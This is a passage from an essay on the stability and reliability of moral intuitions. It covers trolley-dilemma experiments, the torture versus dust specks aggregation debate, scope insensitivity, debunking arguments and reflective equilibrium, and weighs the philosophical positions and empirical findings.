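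If reversals are only noise, we should also expect half of the people who reverse a verdict to reverse it again the next time we ask. Suppose a man approves of an act with probability p each time we ask. His first two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The probability that they differ and he then changes back is p²(1 − p) for yes–no–yes plus p(1 − p)² for no–yes–no, which adds up to p(1 − p). This is half of 2p(1 − p), whatever the value of p. If people had instead changed their minds for good, none of them would reverse again.

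In the third session of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, people who had reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing it again. A rough calculation from the overall rates suggests that about a third of them did. This points to a lot of noise along with some lasting changes of mind, although people who moved to the middle of the scale complicate the comparison.

Random error cannot explain the order effects, because it would not consistently make people less willing to pull the switch after reading about a push. Asking more people, or asking the same people again in the same order, would only measure the biased answer more precisely. An experimenter could average the answers from both orders, but the average may not reflect what a person values.

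Constructed preferences are harder to detect, since an answer that someone constructs anew each week can look like noise. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, gives a clear example from shopping. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay it for various products, and then stated the most they would pay. Those with high numbers offered much more, so an arbitrary number had influenced their valuations. Yet their answers were still orderly, since students with high and low numbers alike offered more for the better of two similar products.

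The philosophers who endorsed different principles after reading the same cases in different orders may similarly have fitted their general view to the judgments they had just given. Consistent answers in the war dilemma do not rule this out, because each person answered in a single session and even Guzmán and colleagues think the rightness function is temporary.

Boerstler and colleagues think their participants changed how they decided from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Limited data would cause some disagreement even if nobody changed, so the team also simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Predictions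 from models of the simulated sessions matched 89% of the time.

But the simulated participants never made mistakes. Real people who applied fixed weights but sometimes erred would also produce models that disagree more than 11% of the time, so noise alone could explain the gap between 80% and 89%. A fairer simulation would include errors at each participant's observed rate. The data also allow a more direct test, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session in the larger experiment. If people construct their preferences anew in each session, their two answers from the same day should agree more often than answers from different days.

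People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are partly stable over time. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Erik Helzer and colleagues asked participants about five such dilemmas, then asked some of them again at least eight days later. Their average answers correlated at 0.66 between the two sessions, so about two thirds of the variation between people reflected lasting differences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same average correlation for individual dilemmas, which was no lower than for many other measures of moral judgment. They still warn against classifying anyone by a single dilemma, since about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

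People can differ from one another in lasting ways even when framing strongly affects their answers. Suppose Ann rates pulling the switch at 7 out of 10 and Ben rates it at 5, and each approves of any action they rate above 4. If reading the footbridge case first lowers both ratings by 2, Ann still approves but Ben doesn't. Ann remains more willing than Ben to sacrifice one person for five, and ratings could correlate perfectly between sessions, but Ben's verdict depends on which case he read first.

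## Torture against dust specks, and adding up small harms

A person can give the same answer to a dilemma over time and across wordings and still contradict her other judgments. This may be true of people who choose the dust specks over the torture, because many of them would also accept a series of small comparisons that together imply the opposite choice.

### The ladder

Yudkowsky described the series in *Circular Altruism*, a post from January 2008. The series starts with one person tortured for fifty years. In the next stage, a googol people (10^100) are each tortured for one second less, which most of us would say is worse. Each later stage takes off another second and multiplies the number of victims by another googol, until each person suffers only a dust speck. If every stage is worse than the one before, the specks are worse than the torture.

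This argument's premises are that "worse than" is transitive and that things get worse if we make a harm slightly milder but inflict it on vastly more people. Bentham's Bulldog calls the second premise Replacement.

Larger steps make the arithmetic easier. Suppose each step halves the length of the torture and multiplies the number of victims by 1,000.

| Step | Length of torture | Victims |
|---|---|---|
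| 0 | 50 years | 1 |
| 1 | 25 years | 1,000 |
| 10 | 18 days | 10^30 |
| 20 | 25 minutes | 10^60 |
| 31 | 0.73 seconds | 10^93 |

The remaining steps make the pain less intense instead of shorter. A few large steps might be enough to reach a dust speck, but the steps can also be very small. Even after a trillion more steps, each with 1,000 times as many victims as the one before, the number of victims would have only about three trillion digits, far smaller than 3^^^3.

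Some readers of the 2026 post objected that suffering doesn't behave like arithmetic. But the argument only requires us to judge which of two outcomes is worse at each step, not to measure pain in numbers. Bentham's Bulldog shows this with hot water. One person in 200-degree water suffers torture, and it is worse for 100 people to be in water a hundredth of a degree cooler. After 9,000 such steps, each with 100 times as many people, there are 10^18,000 people in 110-degree water. If water at that temperature is merely uncomfortable, then discomfort for that many people is worse than torture for one.

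### Giving up transitivity

Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), and Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), use arguments like this one against transitivity. They find it plausible that every step makes things worse, and also that the torture is worse than the specks. Temkin argues that both can be true because different considerations matter in different comparisons. The number of victims can decide which outcome is worse when the pains are similar, but the difference in severity decides when agony is compared with a speck.

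Giving up transitivity means giving up on a utility function, and it leaves anyone with circular preferences open to money pumps. Bentham's Bulldog adds another objection. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and none of them affects the others. Then two ways of comparing A and B together with B and C together give opposite answers. If we match A with B and B with C, the first pair is better in both respects. But if we match B with itself and A with C, the second pair is better in one respect and equal in the other. Temkin could reply that this argument assumes each outcome has a fixed value, which he rejects.

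Even without transitivity, there is a sharp line somewhere on the ladder, a point that Bentham's Bulldog credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. We can compare each harm directly with the original torture. Near the top of the ladder, harming enough people would be worse than torturing one person for fifty years, but those who choose the specks think this isn't true at the bottom, however many people are harmed. So somewhere there are two neighboring, only slightly different harms such that enough cases of one outweigh the torture but no number of cases of the other can. Rejecting transitivity lets someone endorse every step, but it doesn't explain why so much should depend on so small a difference.

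### Limiting which harms count

Alex Voorhoeve defends a middle position on whom we should help in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to lose. Voorhoeve argues that we should add up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim they compete against. To decide which claims qualify, he asks when someone may protect himself instead of helping a stranger who stands to lose more. You may perhaps save yourself from a crippling injury rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. On this view, enough crippling injuries can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can, and no number of dust specks can outweigh torture.

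An example with invented numbers shows the drawback. Suppose we can help only one of three groups, and a claim counts only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Harm we could prevent | Strength of each claim | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Loss of a hand | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Sprained ankle | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With only two options, we save the hands rather than the life, and the ankles rather than the hands. But we save the life rather than the ankles, because a sprained ankle is too minor to count against a death. When we could help any of the three, the ankles again don't count, so we save the hands. Adding the option of saving the life therefore changes our choice from the ankles to the hands, even though we don't save the life.

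Voorhoeve accepts that choices can depend on the available options in this way. He can say that the presence of someone facing death changes which other claims deserve attention. But no single ranking of the three rescues could produce these choices, so someone who follows his principle will fail a consistency test unless the description of each rescue includes the available alternatives.

Others put the limit in pain itself. In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog's follow-up to the first post, one reader suggests that pain becomes different in kind when it is unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. Another points out that small changes often have large effects in nature. For example, if we keep warming a thimble of water slightly and adding more water each time, the water will eventually boil away. A commenter on the first post proposes five levels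 of pain, corresponding to how the nervous system responds, and holds that no amount of pain at a lower level can outweigh pain at a higher one.

If pain did jump between levels, there would be no slightly lesser pain just below the jump, so a series of gradually milder pains would have a gap there. Bentham's Bulldog tries to get around this by varying duration as well. The argument starts with ten minutes of pain just above the supposed threshold. It repeatedly shortens the pain by a second and multiplies the victims by 100,000, until 10^2,995 people each suffer one second. It then replaces each of those seconds with ten minutes of pain just below the threshold. To reject the argument, a believer in the threshold must say either that shortening the pain by a second can outweigh an enormous increase in victims, or that one second above the threshold is worse than ten minutes just below it,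 however many people suffer them.

The commenter with the five levels goes further and would rather prevent a 10^−100 chance of one second of level-five pain than prevent 10^100 years of level-four pain for certain, provided that the years consist of separate experiences. This is consistent, but it gives the boundary between two levels more importance than almost anyone would have expected from the dust speck question alone.

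### Refusing to add across people

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek rejected adding up different people's losses at all. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Five deaths are a loss to each of five people, he argued, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Likewise, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

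Taurek's argument gives a simple reason to choose the specks, since nobody who gets one has nearly as much at stake as the torture victim. But it also blocks the first step of the ladder. If we compare people one at a time, someone facing fifty years of torture has more to lose than any of 1,000 people facing 25 years, so the size of the group gives us no reason to spare the 1,000 instead. Most people who choose the specks would not go that far. They also can't rely on Taurek if they approve of pulling the switch because five deaths are worse than one.

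### Small benefits that cost lives

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross challenges all these attempts to protect the one victim. In his main case, a vast number of people will have minor headaches for another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, should accept that preventing enough headaches would justify the killing. To make this less shocking, he points out that a lower national speed limit would save lives, but most of us don't think that justifies the extra travel time. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) similarly points out that some coal miners will die horribly so that the rest of us can have electricity, but few people think we must give it up.

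Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls Norcross's analogy dubious and argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. One reason to doubt the analogy is that drivers share both the benefits and the risks of a higher speed limit, and nobody chooses who will die. Miners are paid for their risk. The person in the headache case gets nothing, and someone has to kill him deliberately. It is therefore not obviously inconsistent to approve of the higher speed limit but refuse to kill him.

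Norcross's *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) avoids killing and instead compares outcomes. He asks us to accept that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. This seems reasonable because we should expect five deaths from the risks, and the chance that nobody dies is only

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

He also thinks it is better for five million people to run this risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. People seem to act as though they agree, for example when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. If both judgments are right and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

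Someone who accepts limits on adding up harms could deny that one death is better than the five million risks, because each person at risk faces only a tiny chance of death, while the one victim faces certain death. But repeatedly acting on that view, out of respect for individuals, would lead to about five deaths for each life it saved.

Bentham's Bulldog adapts a related argument from Michael Huemer. Let N be an unimaginably large number. We can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or remove a 1/N risk that one person will be tortured. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now suppose the same choice arises on N planets that are too far apart to affect one another. If preventing the stubbed toes is better on each planet, it seems better on all of them together. But if we do that on N planets, the expected number of tortures is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.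 With ten times as many planets, the chance is above 99.99%. So sparing enough people a stubbed toe is better than preventing an almost certain torture.

One could resist this by saying that even the smallest risk of torture outweighs any number of stubbed toes. That would make it wrong to scratch an itchy nose if scratching increased the risk of torture at all. A commenter replies that tiny risks of torture usually come with equally tiny chances of great joy, so the two cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because if torture has absolute priority over small pains, even the slightest imbalance determines whether one should scratch.

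Readers also disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know which victim they would be. One reader, imagining a trillion people, would never accept the risk of being the one tortured. Thornley, in a comment quoted in the second post, concludes instead that if the risk is small enough, each person would be better off accepting it than getting a dust speck for certain. With 3^^^3 people, each person's risk is too small to notice and far smaller than the risks we take to avoid minor discomfort. This argument also challenges Taurek, because it doesn't add one person's specks to another's. But it assumes that we should choose for people as they would choose for themselves before knowing who will be tortured.

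### Consistent ways to choose the specks

A person can choose the specks and still have consistent preferences, provided she rejects Replacement somewhere. Suppose the first speck has a badness of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. The total badness of any number of specks is then less than 2. If torture has a badness of 100, a single function ranks every combination of specks and torture, and torture is worse than any number of specks.

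Ibrahim Dagher defends a view of this kind, which he calls bounded aggregation, although he gives the ordinary additive view a probability of around 0.4. On the bounded view, at least one step of the ladder must not make things worse. If every step did, the total would keep rising from 100, and the specks at the end would total more than 100, but their total stays below 2.

The failure may be less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose the total badness of n bad headaches is

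110 × n / (n + 1 billion),

and for slightly milder headaches the 110 becomes 90. More than ten billion bad headaches are then worse than the torture, but no number of the milder ones is. Even so, two mild headaches are worse than one bad headache when few people have either. The trade fails only in large groups. Five billion bad headaches have a total badness of about 92, which no number of mild headaches can exceed.

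Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that if one torture is worse than any number of specks, and we can rank all the outcomes transitively, then somewhere in the sequence of harms from torture down to specks, some number of cases of one harm must be worse than any number of cases of the next. A single case of the first harm need not be enough.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the weaker break is still hard to believe, because it makes the badness of one person's pain depend on what happens to strangers. Under the headache formula, once 99 billion people have a bad headache, another headache adds only a ten-thousandth as much badness as the first did, even if the other sufferers live in distant galaxies. If the same kind of formula applies to torture, a great deal of torture elsewhere would make torture here almost insignificant. A defender could limit the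 totals only for mild harms, but would then have to explain why torture has no such limit.

The second post also objects that the bounded function gets its result by making later specks less bad. Someone who thinks that no number of specks could outweigh torture probably thinks the same about any number of events that are each as bad as the first speck, and the function doesn't guarantee that. A commenter suggests that all the specks might be equally bad while value itself rises along a curved scale. This changes the description, but a new speck still has a smaller effect on the total when there are already many.

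Another consistent option is a lexical ranking, which works like alphabetical order. An outcome with less torture is always better, and specks matter only when the amounts of torture are equal. This ranking is complete and transitive, and if we count whole victims, a utility function can represent it. For t torture victims and d specks, one such function is

u(t, d) = −t − d/(d + 1).

The specks never subtract as much as 1, so they can't make up for an additional torture victim.

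If torture can vary continuously, for example in length, no utility function can represent a ranking that uses specks only to break ties between equal amounts of torture. Economists usually credit this result to Gérard Debreu's work in 1954. For every length of torture, the outcome with no specks is better than the outcome with one, so a utility function would have to assign them different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different lengths could not overlap, because even a slightly longer torture ranks below a shorter one with a speck. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more possible lengths than fractions, so no such function can exist.

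Even with whole victims, the function above doesn't express absolute priority when risk is involved. One speck lowers it by 1/2 and one torture victim lowers it by 1, so anyone who maximized its expected value would accept almost a 50% risk of torture to avoid one speck. Someone who refuses every such risk violates continuity and has no expected utility function. Yudkowsky's main objection to lexical rankings, in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), is that the lower level would never affect a decision. Almost everything we do slightly changes the risk of some terrible harm, so we would never have a reason to think about specks. He cites Peter Norvig's remark that if Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave strict priority to protecting humans, their other laws would never influence what they did.

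That objection is weaker if we ignore very small risks. But a person who ignores each of many small risks may end up accepting a large one, which is how Huemer's argument works. The bounded function handles risk better, because under it some chance of torture is worth taking to avoid a speck.

### Scope insensitivity

Few people who choose the specks have a bounded function or a lexical ranking in mind. Yudkowsky and Bentham's Bulldog think the choice comes from scope insensitivity, the failure of a judgment to scale with the number of people or things at stake. We picture one person in agony and one person blinking, and the number 3^^^3 barely changes the second picture.

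The best-known evidence comes from a survey that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993. They asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by only 10%. But the researchers also told people that the deaths were much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population, so anyone who cared mainly about the species might reasonably have seen little difference.

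Yudkowsky also notes that people would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. He places the areas in Ontario, but Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard's survey was about the western United States. He also cites an Israeli experiment in which people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the total cost of treatment was the same. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain doesn't multiply, since nobody would defend the view that helping seven more children makes a rescue less valuable.

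Newer research finds the same insensitivity even when experimenters try to prevent it. In *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking* (2023), Maximilian Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people how much they would donate to help one person before asking about a group. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, asking first about one person raised donations, but people did not offer more when the group was larger.

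Insensitivity is not universal, however. Richard Carson reported in 1997 that most of the surveys he reviewed, more than thirty in all, had found people willing to pay more for a larger benefit, though often much less than proportionately. In the war dilemma, participants also saved more soldiers when each civilian death would save more of them. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of how bad people think a harm is. People have limited money, so they may be unable to pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, and they may be paying partly for the satisfaction of having helped.

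Scope insensitivity predicts that people will choose the specks whether there are a million of them or 3^^^3, but a bounded function and a lexical ranking can predict the same thing. Seeing what people choose after working through the ladder would help distinguish these explanations. If someone chose the specks only because she couldn't picture the number, the arithmetic should often change her mind, much as most people would agree on reflection that 200,000 birds matter more than 2,000. Dagher knows the arithmetic and still chooses the specks, so scope insensitivity is at most a partial explanation in his case.

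If nobody has trustworthy intuitions about 3^^^3, the ladder has the same problem. In the version with halving, there are a trillion victims after four steps, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Nobody can picture the later comparisons any better than the final one, so Replacement has to be supported by smaller cases and by its plausibility as a general principle.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that principles deserve more trust than judgments about particular cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, even a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten. This argument would defend Replacement better if the apparent exceptions were random, but they arise where very many people each suffer something trivial. We would expect that pattern if we are bad at imagining large numbers, and also if trivial harms really do stop adding up. Cases with familiar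 numbers, rather than 3^^^3, could help separate these explanations. For example, a country deciding on a speed limit has to weigh a few hundred deaths against millions of slightly longer journeys.

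## Whether a judgment that comes from a heuristic is a mistake

In 2009, two computer scientists published a logic program that could justify refusing to push one person onto the tracks to save five. They thought they were encoding a human value, the principle of double effect. Goetz complained in a 2011 forum post, *Human errors, human values*, that they had worked hard to cripple a reasoning system with human irrationality.

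The dust-speck case raises the same problem. Some people defended choosing the specks by saying that human values include rounding tiny harms down to zero, while Yudkowsky called the choice an error. Goetz wanted a general procedure for telling values from errors before anyone builds human values into machines, but neither side had one.

Discovering that a heuristic produced a judgment does not tell us whether the judgment is mistaken, because heuristics can be reliable. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) uses an example from Kamm. To find out whether a whole number is divisible by three, you can add up its digits and check whether the sum is divisible by three. This shortcut never fails. We can show that it works because we know which numbers are divisible by three, and psychologists can identify bad shortcuts in reasoning about probability because they can calculate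 the probabilities. In the footbridge case, however, people disagree about the right answer. Berker therefore objects that we can't call the refusal to push a sloppy shortcut to the moral truth until we know what that truth is.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses support once we see what caused it. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *Ethics and intuitions* (2005), and Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), used such arguments against intuitions like the refusal to push. With the focus on personal force that Greene adopted later, the argument runs as follows:

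1. People refuse to push because they respond to personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference.
3. A judgment that responds to something morally irrelevant deserves no weight.
4. So the refusal to push deserves no weight.

Personal force explains only some of the refusals. In the trap door experiment, 41% of participants did not approve of dropping the man onto the track even with a switch, and the argument gives us no reason to dismiss their judgment.

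People also sometimes accept killing with personal force. In a case of Kamm's that Berker discusses, five people are sitting on a giant rotating tray in the path of a trolley. You can push the tray to swing them out of the way, but the tray will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, even though your muscles drive the tray into him.

Railton found more exceptions by polling his ethics students. In one case, you can save five people by beckoning to a large man, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it. In another, you can wave the five off the track, but a sixth person will misread the gesture and step into the trolley's path. Only 42% would beckon, but 87% would wave. Neither gesture involves force, so something else must explain the difference. In a third case, 70% would shove a man onto a suicide bomber to save five bus passengers. Railton stresses that the polls were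 informal, and each had only about 40 respondents.

Some people may refuse to push the man because they doubt it would work. Berker points out that in a 2009 experiment by Greene's team, participants who didn't accept that killing the man was certain to save the five were more likely to reject killing him. They might share Greene's ethical views and reject the killing only because of that doubt.

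The claim that personal force is morally irrelevant is easier to defend. Caviola and Greene imagine that a desperate friend calls you from a footbridge for advice, and argue that you wouldn't ask whether he would have to use his hands or could open a trap door with a switch. They admit that treating personal force as irrelevant is a value judgment, but say that people can accept it without being utilitarians.

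Berker thinks that the argument depends entirely on this value judgment, and that it would be just as plausible without any mention of emotion, brain areas or evolution. He is right about the brain scans, but surveys are still useful. A person who refuses to push may think that she objects to using someone as a means. She may learn only from the trap door experiment that having to use her muscles might be influencing her, and she can't reject that influence until she knows about it.

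The moral premise also becomes less plausible if the refusal responds to something more complicated than force. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm argues that permissibility depends on how the harm relates to the good. At the switch, turning the trolley itself removes the threat to the five, and it also kills the one. Similarly, in the rotating tray case, moving the five to safety kills the bystander. On the footbridge, the trolley must hit the man before anyone is safe. Kamm connects the prohibition on such killings with the idea that people have a high moral status, which makes it wrong to use them in this way even to save more lives. Someone can reject this idea, but it is not obviously irrelevant in the way that the use of muscles is.

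Her approach has a drawback too. Berker notes that nearly every principle philosophers have proposed to explain the trolley cases has a known counterexample. Philosophers who keep adjusting a principle to fit their intuitions may end up describing those intuitions without justifying them.

A judgment that responds to something irrelevant may still be correct. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that Singer's own best-known argument, his case for giving much more to famine relief, starts from the judgment that a man walking past a drowning child ought to save the child even if he gets his suit muddy. People feel a stronger duty to a child in front of them than to one in a distant country, and Singer thinks distance is morally irrelevant. By the third premise, we should therefore ignore our judgment about the drowning child. Singer instead keeps that judgment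 and changes the one about the distant child. An irrelevant influence gives us a reason to judge two cases alike, but it doesn't determine which judgment to change.

Berker adds that people who defend refusing to push can likewise accuse those who approve of pushing of ignoring something relevant, such as the fact that the man who dies gains nothing from the others' survival. Deciding whether that fact is relevant means returning to the original dispute about the footbridge.

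### Evolution and unfamiliar problems

Singer also asked why we should give any weight to intuitions that are the "biological residue" of our evolutionary history. He saw no moral difference between killing someone in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing someone in a way that became possible only recently.

But evolution presumably also shaped the intuitions behind utilitarianism. Singer replied that the preference for one death over five does not seem to be an outcome of our evolutionary past, but Berker finds this hard to believe. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane argued that such arguments are difficult to confine to the beliefs they are meant to attack. For example, utilitarians believe that suffering is bad, and it is easy to see why natural selection would favor creatures with that belief.

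Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered in 2012 that selection can't easily explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, since acting on it would often help strangers and disadvantage one's own children. This is a good defense of impartiality, but impartiality is only the requirement to count everyone's good equally. Utilitarians also need a view of what is good for people, and they would be left without one if evolutionary origins discredit the belief that suffering is bad.

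Greene makes a different argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). Our automatic reactions depend on trial and error, whether by our ancestors, our culture or ourselves. It would take what he calls a cognitive miracle for them to be reliable about problems that none of us has had enough experience with, so we should rely more on deliberate reasoning for those problems. Unlike the argument about personal force, this one doesn't require us to decide in advance which features of a case matter.

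The dust-speck case is clearly unfamiliar in this sense, since nobody has experience with 3^^^3 people. The footbridge case is harder to classify, because people have plenty of experience with shoving but almost none with shoves that are certain to save five lives. Greene's argument gives us a reason to worry that the refusal to push ignores the five, but deliberate reasoning also depends on premises. Someone who reasons that fewer deaths are always better is extending a principle from ordinary rescues to a case in which the rescuer has to kill.

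Railton thinks intuitions can work in some new situations because they draw on a learned model of how people behave. Just as a native speaker can hear that a new sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, a person may sense that something is wrong with the push. Railton asked his students how their trust in a roommate would change if they learned what the roommate had done in each case.

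| What the roommate did | Trust more | Trust the same | Trust less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled the switch | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Pushed the man off the footbridge | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Waved to the five | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Beckoned to the man | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Pushed the man onto the bomber | 41% | 39% | 20% |

In the same class, 41% of the students had said that one should push the man off the footbridge, yet no student would trust a roommate more for doing so. Their distrust therefore did not come only from thinking the act was wrong. Some research also supports their distrust. Railton cites several studies in which people who approved of pushing scored higher on measures of psychopathy or lower on measures of empathy.

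If he is right, the refusal is based on accurate information that counting deaths leaves out, but that information is about the person who pushes. A callous person can do the right thing, and Railton says his students need not treat the undesirable character of people who push as a decisive reason to let five die. So even when a well-trained intuition is right about whom to trust, following it can lead to the wrong act.

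### Ways of telling a value from an error

John Rawls described a procedure he called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles and, where they conflict, revises whichever she finds less credible, until they all fit together. The judgments and principles she still endorses then count as her values, and those she gave up count as errors.

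Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, argues that the role of heuristics in moral judgment shows why we should not test moral theories by how well they fit our judgments. If the judgments are unreliable, a theory gains nothing by fitting them. Berker cites Folke Tersman's reply to Singer that wide reflective equilibrium can handle evidence that some intuitions are unreliable, since it includes background information such as where our judgments come from.

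It is harder to tell reflection from rationalization. One commenter on Goetz's post decided that torture was unacceptable, then tried to make his utility function give that answer by rounding small harms to zero, and was appalled when he noticed what he was doing. Reflective equilibrium allows adjusting a principle to fit a judgment, but the new principle must also give acceptable answers in other cases. If the harm of a dust speck is exactly zero, there is nothing wrong with blowing dust into a stranger's eye for no reason, and someone who rejects that conclusion needs a different principle.

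Reflection can also change people's minds quickly. Railton asked his students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to avoid hitting five pedestrians, and 38% said yes. He then asked whose position they had imagined themselves in, and about two thirds said the rider's. After seeing this result, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. Many had apparently taken the rider's side without noticing and didn't endorse doing so on reflection. Railton contrasts this shift with the persistent difference between responses to the switch and footbridge cases. But in one recent class, 56% approved of pushing in the footbridge case by the end of the term, so that difference may also shrink with reflection.

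Different people may reach different conclusions about which of their reactions are values and which are biases. *Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the same problem as Goetz's post, describes values as a network that can settle into many stable arrangements, including a Catholic one, a Nazi one and a modern cosmopolitan one. People inside each arrangement find their own conclusions obvious. The order in which someone considers the cases may also affect their conclusions, as it did for the philosophers who endorsed different principles after reading the same cases in different orders.

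Another commenter on Goetz's post proposed treating like cases alike. If people judged a runaway subway car differently from a runaway trolley, we would call the difference an error and apply one of the judgments to both. Butterfill, in *Lecture 06*, quotes a similar principle from Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, that we should stop drawing a moral distinction between two similar cases if experiments show that our reason for judging them differently doesn't justify the difference.

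This works well for pushing someone by hand and dropping him through a trap door, because hardly anyone thinks the use of hands matters. But we could restore consistency either by approving of both acts or by rejecting both. Thomson took the second course with the switch case, concluding in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) that the bystander may not pull the switch after all. One of her reasons was that a bystander who would not sacrifice himself to save the five should not make a stranger do so. Utilitarians and Thomson can both claim to treat like cases alike, yet they disagree about whether to pull the switch.

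We could instead call it a mistake to follow a rule when doing so defeats the rule's purpose. If the aversion to pushing exists because pushing usually hurts people, then following it defeats its purpose when five people die as a result. Goetz tested this approach by comparing punishment with sex. He had argued in an earlier post that people want to punish criminals even when a painless and cheaper method would prevent crime. Most readers called this a mistake, because the desire to punish may have evolved to reduce crime and we can now do that more effectively in other ways. But the desire for sex evolved for reproduction, and although there are more efficient ways to reproduce than spending years looking for sexual partners, few people would conclude that we should get rid of the desire.

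*Ethics is not geometry* adds cases in which following our desires instead of their evolutionary purpose also seems wrong. We don't think couples who use birth control are making a mistake, so we apparently side with the desire for sex over its purpose. By the same reasoning, a taste for sugar and fat would be a genuine value even when it ruins our health, and if the world were full of friendly robotic snakes, our fear of them would be a value to preserve. Most of us side with the desire in some cases and the purpose in others, so we must be using some further standard to decide.

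People can also easily misjudge whether a rule still serves its purpose. *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* (Freiman, 2015) discusses a taxi driver whose passenger runs off without paying. Passengers pay partly because they expect drivers to come after them, so the anger that makes her chase him still serves a purpose. It looks like a leftover from life in small groups because she will probably never see him again and catching him would cost more than the fare.

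Suppose, with invented numbers, that each driver gives 1,000 rides a year at $20 each, and that chasing a passenger who runs without paying recovers the fare but takes $50 of working time. If most drivers give chase, only 10 of each driver's passengers run. A driver who chases all 10 loses $500 of working time, while one who lets them go loses $200 in fares, so each driver is better off letting them go. But if all drivers do this and 100 passengers start to run, each driver loses $2,000. Each chase is wasteful on its own, but drivers as a group are much better off if they are disposed to chase. Someone who classified each chase as an error and trained drivers to stop would raise each driver's yearly loss from $500 to $2,000.

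Goetz's readers could still be right about punishment, since he stipulates in his example that a painless method works just as well. Freiman's argument does not refute the charge that the desire for sex fails to serve reproduction. We first have to decide whether the purpose that matters is evolution's, society's or our own.

A fourth approach is to judge the options side by side. Ilana Ritov and Tehila Kogut ran the Israeli experiment in which people gave more to save one child than to save eight. They found that the preference for the single child disappeared when people had to choose between the two. Most of us would trust the direct comparison, because the number of children is easy to overlook when we see only one request.

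Comparing trolley cases gives less clear results. Reading the footbridge case first made people less willing to pull the switch, whereas Unger's added options made them more willing to sacrifice the heavy man. Which judgment changes seems to depend on which other cases or options are presented with it. Railton also suspected that posing several cases in one class encouraged his students to look consistent, although nobody had told them which cases were alike. Comparison is most useful when it draws attention to something that people already agree is important, such as the number of children.

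### What would count as the error

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral judgment mistaken. Suppose a man would drop someone through a trap door to save five people but would not push that person to save them. He agrees that the two acts differ only in the use of muscles and that this difference is morally irrelevant.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. For a realist, at least one of the man's opinions is false, and he can't find out which just by making them consistent. He might resolve the conflict by deciding that pushing is right, and so replace a true belief with a false one. The realist therefore needs some reason to think that our moral judgments are sensitive to the truth.

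Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution makes it hard for realists to explain why our values would match moral truths. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to those truths, a match would be a remarkable coincidence. If selection favored true moral beliefs, realists must explain how their truth helped our ancestors survive. A simpler explanation is that selection favored certain beliefs because they led people to care for their children and cooperate, whether or not the beliefs were true. Richard Joyce draws the broader conclusion that all our moral judgments are unjustified. Both arguments threaten a realist's confidence that pushing is right as much as her confidence that it is wrong.

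Street's own view, constructivism, is that what is right or valuable depends on what follows from a person's evaluative standpoint, so there is no independent truth that our evolved judgments could fail to match. The man's error is the conflict among his own opinions. He should push if the rest of his values favor saving more lives, and leave the trap door shut if they favor never using anyone as a means. Two people could correctly reach different answers. A drawback is that someone with monstrous but fully coherent values would make no error, although some constructivists, following Kant, argue that certain moral requirements follow from any rational agent's standpoint.

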